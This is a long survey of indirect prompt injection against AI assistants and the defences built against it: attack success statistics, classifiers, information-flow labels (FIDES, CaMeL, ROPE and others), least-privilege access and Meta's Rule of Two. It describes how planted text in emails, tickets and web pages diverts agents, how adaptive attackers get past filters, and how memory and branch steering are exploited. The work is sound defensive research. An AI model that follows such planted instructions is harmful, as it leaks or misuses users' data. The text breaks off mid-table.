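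In a comparison from the time of GPT-5.2, VentureBeat found that only one of three developers had published how attack success rates grew between 1 and 200 attempts. VentureBeat also described an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. That test used jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user and sees each answer. Someone who plants text in an email usually gets less feedback, though an assistant that replies to tickets may provide some.

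Neither INFUSE nor the published competition results include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so they can't be used to rank the newest systems. The competition has continued, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

### Training and filters

Developers try to reduce the success rate in two main ways. They train the model on examples that contain planted instructions, so that it learns to carry out the user's request and ignore the attacker's. They also use a separate classifier to read incoming text and block anything that looks like an attack.

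Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a defence added through training, by comparing two protected models with the Llama models they were built from. The training cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the larger one.

They tested filters and prompt changes on a harder set of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents had done badly on them.

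| Defence | What it does | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | Blocks text that a classifier flags | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks text that a classifier flags | 43.8% |
| Rewriting | Rephrases incoming text as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Markers | Labels incoming text as untrusted | 25.7% |
| Repeated instructions | Reminds the model to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |

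The defences did not all run on the same tasks, so small differences in this table mean little. Rewriting increased attacks on two of the five models. Repeated instructions worked best, but they had mixed effects on ordinary work. One model completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks, and another completed 16.9 points fewer.

Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are general safety classifiers for chat, and a filter built for prompt injection might do better. But because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter could still raise mostly false alarms. If one page in 100,000 contains planted text, a filter that catches every such page but wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Google had a version of this problem in its scan and used both a model and human reviewers to sort the results, but an assistant answering a user can't wait for a human reviewer.

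Filters also fail against determined attackers, as EchoLeak and ReLeak showed in Copilot.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same attacks against every defence, so a defence may score well because it recognises those particular attacks. A real attacker can study the defence, see what fails and try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that defences that had looked strong on fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them. Dziemian and colleagues, who cite the paper, write that the latest adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate.

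The competition is consistent with this. Participants broke all 13 models, including the larger version of SecAlign, which had been one of the best defences in INFUSE. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that INFUSE's attacks did not adapt to the target model, so the 14.3% for repeated instructions is best read as the rate for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Adaptive tests measure only what a particular group of attackers managed in the time they had, so a better attacker or a longer test may find more attacks that work.

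### Why a low success rate is not a limit

Let p be the chance that one attempt works. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5%, the rate for the most robust model in the competition, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
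|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Each connector that brings in untrusted text can expose an assistant to more planted instructions, which raises the chance that at least one works even if the model is no easier to fool. Suppose a company's assistant reads 60 emails with planted text in a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is 26%. If the company also connects its ticket system and the assistant reads 30 malicious tickets with the same chance of working, the total rises to 36%. Adding ten malicious shared files brings it to 39%.

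To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, p would have to be about 0.001%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, which is more than all the competition's participants made against all 13 models combined. The result would also apply only to attackers like those in the test.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, and this can make the formula wrong in either direction.

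In the competition, the formula overstated the risk. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some scenarios were much easier than others and that successes were concentrated in a few of them. Similarly, a model that ignores an email once may keep ignoring it even if an attacker sends it a thousand times.

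The formula understates the risk when attackers reuse attacks that have worked. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, and at least half worked again. An attacker who already has a working text therefore has a chance of success closer to 50% than to 0.5%. The text may also work on other models. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

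A low success rate for planted instructions may make a company's risk look smaller than it is. A criminal can test privately on the same commercial assistant and send only the text that works, so the one attempt the victim receives is likely to work. Repeated attempts also help defenders, because a failed attack may alert the vendor and lead to a fix.

### What developers expect

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Gavish attributes the difficulty to increasingly autonomous models that read a wide range of content.

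OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a post on a personal blog. Both positions are close to the one David C took for the NCSC in 2025. These developers sell assistants that read untrusted text, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty, though saying that nobody can solve it also lowers their customers' expectations.

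Developers are therefore paying for repeated attacks on their own systems. In November 2026, Reflection described a new three-week Gray Swan bounty it was sponsoring with other AI companies. The bounty targets production agents, meaning the model and the software that customers use, so participants have to get past the surrounding safeguards as well as the model's training.

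## Tracking where data came from

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow planted text, but some attacks still get through. Information-flow control uses ordinary software outside the model to block the harmful tool calls that result. That software checks where the data came from, so rewording the planted text does not help the attacker. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of information-flow control in 1976.

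### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Every item an assistant reads carries a provenance label with two parts. The integrity label marks the item as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an outsider could have written it. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses both labels in FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft.

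Anything the model derives from several items takes the most restrictive combination of their labels:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Each item has an integrity label, i, and a set of permitted readers, R. The join symbol, ⊔, means "the most restrictive combination". Combining trusted data (T) with untrusted data (U) gives an untrusted result, so T ⊔ U = U. R₁ ∩ R₂ is the set of people who may read both items. Taint tracking means carrying these labels forward and checking them before an action.

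Suppose a customer called Ana files a ticket, and a support agent asks the assistant to answer it. The assistant reads the ticket and then a page on the internal wiki.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket | U | Ana, staff |
| Wiki page | T | Staff |
| Reply based on both | U | Staff |

In symbols, (U, {Ana, staff}) ⊔ (T, {staff}) = (U, {staff}).

Before the assistant sends the reply, a policy checks the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a common policy for tools that send data out. It permits a call if the decision to make it came from a trusted context, or if every recipient may read the data. The reply to Ana fails both tests because the context contains her ticket, which makes it untrusted, and she is not allowed to read the wiki.

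If the assistant had read only the ticket, the policy would have permitted the reply, since Ana may read her own words. The policy would also have permitted a reply based only on the wiki, because no outsider could have influenced the decision to send it. It blocks the reply only when the assistant has read both, the attack path that separate reviews of the ticket and wiki connectors would miss.

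The same check blocks harmless replies. If the assistant reads a wiki page on delivery times and then tries to tell Ana that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the label is still (U, {staff}), and the policy doesn't take the reply's content into account.

A decision can reveal information even when the text does not. If an assistant writes to Ana only when the wiki says she is due a refund, the mere arrival of a message tells her something. *SPA* (2026) therefore adds a label for the circumstances in which a step runs:

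λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

The x's are the step's inputs, λ is the label of each, and pc is the combined label of every condition that led to the step.

### CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models so that the one with tools never reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which combines this split with labels. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

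*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes its parts. If a support agent asks for Ana to be told the delivery date of the order in her ticket, they work as follows:

1. A planning model receives the support agent's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the date and sends it to Ana.
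2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the order number, the interpreter gives the ticket to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks these records.

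If the ticket contains planted instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return the wrong order number. It can't add a tool call or send instructions to the planning model.

Fixing the plan protects the sequence of actions but not the data used in them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this with a formal model in which an injection cannot add calls to a fixed plan. It also gives an example in which planted text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends as intended. Labels that record where data came from can stop this leak. The paper adds that labels following only data are not enough for every plan, because a plan may also make decisions based on untrusted text.

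Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's protection depends on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. CaMeL does not protect against instructions hidden in a connector's tool descriptions.

CaMeL's protection also depends on its interpreter tracking every label correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies cases where it does not. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. When a plan fails, CaMeL retries from outside the interpreter, so the new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on what went wrong. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

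### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of them. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

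Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models.

| | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 | 0 |

Some of the attacked runs did not finish, and with so few tasks the percentages are uncertain by more than 20 points. Even so, the checks clearly blocked a lot of legitimate work. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies turned on.

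Few attacks succeeded with the checks off, which shows that the fixed plan stops many attacks on its own. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. For example, the plan for summarising recent payments contains no call that sends money. Labels matter mainly in the other 47 pairings, where the plan already includes the tool calls and files the attack needs.

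### FIDES

A CaMeL plan can't change in response to what the tools return, while FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The planner calls the mail tool.
2. FIDES compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the context window. It shows the planner the trusted fields. It stores untrusted ones, such as the text of each email, in variables and shows only their names.
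3. The planner has a quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
4. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner does not open.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable. A policy engine checks the labels before the call runs.

The planner can also open a variable and read the raw text. The context window then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later call that requires a trusted context.

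FIDES guarantees that secret data does not pass directly into a place where an attacker can read it, provided the labels and policies are correct. An attacker could still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such inference too would forbid most public actions after the agent had read anything secret. Like CaMeL, FIDES depends on tools and their descriptions being trustworthy.

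Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent that has the same labels and policies but hides nothing.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

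Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few as successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them and found that they were scoring errors or did nothing the policy forbade.

FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, mainly because it hides text in variables. With its policy checks off, FIDES completed an average of 60.6% of tasks, about 24 percentage points below the unprotected agent. Turning the checks on lowered the average by another 11 points. GPT-4o often confused the variables or made unnecessary calls. Newer models handle the variables better. When Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-5 and let a person approve any blocked call, it completed 78.9% of tasks, compared with 72.3% for an ordinary agent.

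### Label creep

The join can only make a label more restrictive, so as an assistant reads more, its context window becomes untrusted and fewer people may see the result. This problem is known as label creep. For example, if the assistant combines a page that only the payroll team may read with one that only engineers may read, only people on both teams may see the result.

If outsiders wrote one in five of the items an assistant reads, and each item is drawn independently, the chance that the context window is still trusted after n items is 0.8ⁿ.

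| Items read | Chance that the context is still trusted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

Connecting a mailbox or a ticket queue raises the share of outside text an assistant reads, so its context becomes untrusted sooner. An assistant that could act on its own after reading the wiki may no longer be able to if it checks email first.

On AgentDojo, turning on the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack tasks. The rate did not fall in travel tasks, where many of the tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal nothing confidential. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many useful actions need a trusted context, as well as on how much untrusted text the agent reads.

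Companies might reduce label creep by dividing the work among several agents, so that what one agent reads does not taint the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as bringing in sensitive data, and measured the share of all calls that ended up labeled sensitive.

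The creep was lowest when agents could talk to each other directly, because messages did not pass through other agents and taint them. Adding agents also reduced it, but created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the creep further.

No arrangement eliminated it, not even an ideal one with exactly the connections each task needed. Gregory and colleagues assumed that agents never forget a label and that nobody can remove one, so a real system could do better. They conclude that designers also need a safe way to relax labels.

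### Hiding raw text from the planner

CaMeL and FIDES limit label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. This works best when the user's request already determines what to do. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA, an improved version of FIDES, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where the user wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent could do this without reading other people's posts. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no human approval. The same attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model.

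Many tasks depend on what the text says. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. For example, an assistant that sorts support tickets has to choose its next action based on what customers wrote, so hiding every ticket from the planner is not enough.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) hides the text of tool results from the main agent without using labels. The main agent creates a temporary worker for each tool call, and the worker reads the result in its own context window. Only a value in a preset format returns to the main agent. Workers can create further workers, so the agent does not have to fix its plan at the start.

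This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%. Adding safeguards that check tool calls and clean incoming text reduced it to 0.78%. AgentSys completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks succeeded.

Wen and colleagues explain that a worker's short-lived context helps because it disappears before planted text can have a lasting effect. In an ordinary agent, the text stays in the context window and affects every later decision. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the planted text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth.

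AgentSys stays useful by giving up the guarantee that it will block every attack. A few attacks still succeed, and an attacker could find them by trying repeatedly. FIDES's policy, by contrast, will block an untrusted call every time if the label is correct.

### Constrained outputs

A quarantined model that can only answer yes or no can't pass a paragraph of planted instructions to the planner. An answer with n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight ticket queues at most 3. FIDES can add an answer's type to the answer's label, which lets a policy accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

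This suits an assistant that sorts tickets. Planted text could make the assistant send a ticket to the wrong queue, but could not make it name a new queue or request a customer's records.

The bits add up when the assistant asks many questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can select any of 1,024 paths through a plan, and a single wrong answer may be enough for an attack if it approves a refund. Limiting an answer's format also doesn't make the answer true. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because most of the tasks did not need it, so FIDES's figures don't measure how well it works.

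### Approving an item

A user can also declare an untrusted item safe, which security researchers call endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a protected tool. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate tool calls.

PRUDENTIA gives its planner the applicable labels and policies so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily and decide when to request endorsement. This made a large difference with GPT-5.

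| Agent with GPT-5 | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, every important action needs approval | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With the older GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approval. It also cost more to run in these tests, at about 4 to 6 US cents per task, compared with 1.5 to 3 cents for FIDES and around 1 cent or less for an ordinary labelled agent.

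Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the user would grant every one. The experiment measured how much endorsement reduces the user's work, but not how often users would endorse a malicious email. Endorsing a malicious email is worse than approving one bad call, because the planner then treats the whole email as trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lift confidentiality labels this way, because whether someone should share a secret depends heavily on the situation.

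Garby and colleagues tested a version in which the planning model, not the user, decides in advance what to endorse. Their banking agent, RANDORI, runs in a small programming language whose label tracking they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Removing endorsement lowered completion from 75% to 62.5% with one other model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. With endorsement, two attacks succeeded across 1,296 runs under attack.

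### Rules for a single value

A blanket rule against untrusted data would block a payment even when the user wants the agent to take the account number from an email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a rule for each sensitive part of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient, based on what the user requested.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Alice emailed. Under ROPE, a language model first reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and sets a rule that the account number is allowed to come from Alice. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text. It uses the mail system's authentication to check which messages are really from Alice, so an email that only has her name on it does not count. When the agent tries to pay, the software checks that the exact account number appears in a source the rule accepts.

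Three kinds of source can qualify: the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, and protected records such as a log of the user's past payments. Because the agent can still choose its own steps, ROPE blocks less work than a fixed plan does.

On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, ROPE kept the attack success rate between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence, but about half of all attacks on the undefended model succeeded. With the three defences that Ma and colleagues single out for comparison, the completion rate was between 6.7% and 18.3%.

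Ma and colleagues proved that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach a protected part of a tool call. The proof does not cover unprotected parts, such as the wording of a message. It also assumes that messages from Alice can be trusted. If an attacker controls her account, or she pastes a stranger's text into her email, authentication still identifies the message as hers.

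### Influence through the model's reasoning

Conventional taint tracking follows a piece of data through a program's memory. But a language model can paraphrase planted text, or choose a different tool because of it without copying a word. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for these less visible kinds of influence after an agent has finished a task.

NeuroTaint first compares the meaning of each tool call with everything the agent read, so it can recognise a paraphrase. If it finds no match, it tests whether suspect text still influenced the call by replacing that text with neutral content and checking whether the agent would still have made the call. It also keeps labels on saved memories that record where they came from. Without these labels, an agent could save a stranger's text and later treat it as its own knowledge. Radware used a similar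 gap to make its attack on ChatGPT persist.

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real links in 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, and 92.1% of the links it reported were real. Its score combining these two measures was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is designed to find.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to FIDES, which tries to block dangerous calls rather than explain them. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, treats a planner's context as untrusted from the moment the planner opens a poisoned search result, so the policy can block the next sensitive call without establishing which words influenced it. NeuroTaint explains a call more precisely, which can help investigators after a theft, but it can't prevent the theft because it analyzes the call only after the agent has made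 it.

A tool that could identify quickly enough which text influenced a call would reduce label creep, because the call would inherit only that text's labels. *Sightline* (2026) attempts this. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels while missing a real influence in 3.9% of runs. No attack got past an integrity policy in that test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests labels that estimate how much an output depends on each source. Both replace a consistently cautious rule with an estimate that can be wrong, and an attacker may learn to cause the errors.

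MELON, another defence described by Wen and colleagues, checks what caused a tool call before the agent acts. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes similar tool calls anyway, the retrieved text probably caused them. The extra model runs add overhead, which Wen and colleagues warn grows as tasks get longer.

### Costs and remaining failures

The main designs fail in different ways. The figures below come from different models and tests, so they show the rough size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the designs.

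| Design | Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, *SecureClaw*'s rerun | 29.9% | 0 of 629 | Blocks much legitimate work |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 50.0% | None | Tasks that depend on untrusted text |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 64.4% | 0.78% | No guarantee |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 36.7% | 0.3% | Unprotected parts of a call |

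A company could reasonably choose different designs for different jobs. An assistant that makes payments needs a firm guarantee, even if that means refusing some requests. One that sorts incoming mail has to read strangers' text all day, and a small chance of error may be acceptable if the assistant can't send anything.

### False content in a permitted action

Labels control where data may go and which data may influence an action, but they can't establish whether the data is true. When a user asks for a summary of three emails, an attacker who wrote one of them may get the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest requiring trusted content as well as a trusted decision, but that policy would forbid the summary.

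In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Nothing in the sequence of tool calls was unusual. Garby and colleagues report that the same task accounted for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as an attack. The few attacks recorded against FIDES and another recent system, TACIT, include similar cases. Garby and colleagues take this as evidence that all defences of this kind share a limit.

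A fixed plan is also easier to misdirect when it has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so it has to plan in advance for cookie notices, failed clicks and other surprises. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The adapted system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

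An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan, but a misleading web page can cause the agent to take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one demonstration, the agent mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice and clicked it. Labels help little here, because a click on a screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues also tested cross-checking with another model and with the page's code, and found weaknesses in both methods.

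The altered reports that spread through Copilot in Word are a workplace example. An untrusted label on such a report could warn the next reader, but every unaltered report based on a supplier's document would carry the same label.

### Who supplies the labels

AgentDojo came with no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave FIDES a perfect list of the places where planted text could appear, which no company has. No attacks succeeded, which shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but the test didn't measure how often real labels would be right. Kolluri and colleagues likewise marked posts as untrusted and the buttons on GitLab and Reddit as trusted, and ROPE relies on a list of protected fields that someone has checked.

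Commercial connectors already have some of the information needed to label data. Microsoft's index stores an access list with each item, which could serve as a confidentiality label. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. GitHub's Lockdown mode uses a simple integrity label, filtering text by whether its author has permission to change the code. None of these studies tested an agent with labels from a commercial connector.

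Integrity is harder to record than confidentiality, because one wiki page can mix text by employees and outsiders. A single label would have to mark the whole page as trusted or untrusted. FIDES can label each field separately, which works well for a ticket with a sender, a date and a message, but less well for a long document by several people.

Someone also has to keep the labels up to date. Costa and colleagues wrote software around each tool to label its results, and a company would need the same for every tool its connectors add. The developer of a connector is best placed to label its data, but a malicious developer could mark planted text as trusted, and the policy would let it through. An assistant could instead treat every result as untrusted unless a trusted developer has labelled it as trusted. That is safe, but it worsens label creep with each connector the company adds.

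## Giving each connector less access

Labels control what an assistant may do with data it has already read. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs, keeps much of the data from reaching the assistant. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for putting this kind of prevention ahead of detection because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

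A company can reduce a connector's access in five ways. Suppose an assistant is answering Ana's ticket about a late parcel:

- Fewer tools. The assistant can search tickets and draft a reply, but it has no tool for issuing refunds.
- Narrower OAuth scopes. Its permission for the mail service covers reading but not sending.
- Fewer records. It can open Ana's ticket and Ana's orders, but not other customers'.
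- Fewer connectors at once. The shared drive stays disconnected while the assistant works on the ticket.
- Shorter permission. Its access to Ana's orders ends when the ticket closes.

These limits affect different parts of an attack. Removing a tool can block one way of sending data out, and restricting records reduces what an attacker can steal through planted text. A time limit protects against planted text that arrives after the permission expires.

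### Why standard scopes are too coarse

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 79 functions that Gmail offers to outside software and only 10 scopes to control them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as sending an email, but not the details, such as who receives it. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant needs permission to send one email to one person, but a scope for sending mail lets it email anyone. The mail server can't distinguish a message the user wanted from one the assistant sent because of planted text.

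Some extensions to OAuth narrow the access a connector gets. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes one extension that ties an access token to a particular service and another that lets a request include structured details of the actions the program is requesting. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which authorises only the specific operations the user's task implies. In the developers' own tests, on AgentDojo and a deployment of OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

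It can also be hard to say which set of permissions is the smallest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, there was no single smallest set, because two or more sets would each do the job and each allowed something the others didn't. To edit a message in a Teams channel, for example, an app could hold permissions that cover 6 operations or permissions that cover 265. The share was 3.2% for Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the shares could differ for the work that real assistants do.

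Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4, but permissions with the same rating can give access to very different numbers of endpoints (addresses for particular operations). For example, two permissions rated 4 both let an app list and create permission grants, but one gives access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among permissions that were each sufficient for a task. The models chose the one covering the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they had only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also had the number of operations each one covered. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

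### Splitting connectors between sessions

An assistant with all five connectors from the earlier example (wiki, tickets, email, web search and shared drive) has 64 attack paths in a single session. The company could instead divide the connectors among three sessions, each with its own context window.

| Session | Sources of untrusted text | Sources of sensitive data | Exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
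| Wiki and tickets | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Email and drive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Web search | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 10 |

The company still uses every connector, but only 10 of the 64 paths remain. Running each connector in its own session would reduce that to 3, although the assistant then couldn't look up a wiki page while answering a ticket.

This works only if no session can read anything another session has written, including through shared memory. Suppose a web page gets the search session to save an instruction to memory, and the email session later loads it. The email session then has three sources of untrusted text instead of two, and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths instead of 8. If all three sessions can read and write the same memory, all 64 paths return, because any source can leave instructions there and any session can leave data for another to send out. The count of zero paths for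 the web search session also assumes that the user doesn't paste confidential text into it.

Splitting access makes some tasks impossible for the assistant, such as checking a customer's ticket against an earlier email. An employee can copy the information across, but may copy planted text along with it. Maloyan and Namiot found a similar drawback when they stopped data from passing between servers.

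### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should not work autonomously if its task needs all three properties and can't continue in a fresh context window. A person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Property C includes changing data as well as sending it out, while Willison's version covers only sending it out, so Meta's rule also applies to an attack that deletes files.

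Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. Without A, it reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds no private data. Without C, it sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Each version gives up something people want from an email assistant, and the one without B loses the most because it can't work with a user's private mail.

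In the split example, the web search session satisfies the rule because it has no sensitive data. The other two sessions each have all three properties and still need supervision. If the company removed the reply tool from the session with the wiki and tickets, that session would satisfy the rule too, but an employee would have to send every answer.

An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently turns off outside communication before opening internal systems. Planted text from the web remains in the context window and can still distort the agent's answer, but the agent can no longer send the internal data out.

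Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also depends on someone classifying each connector correctly. A company that treats its wiki as trusted will misapply the rule if guests can edit the wiki.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. It instead describes agents that can do fewer things. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful effects.

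| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any request the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Changing course because of what it reads |
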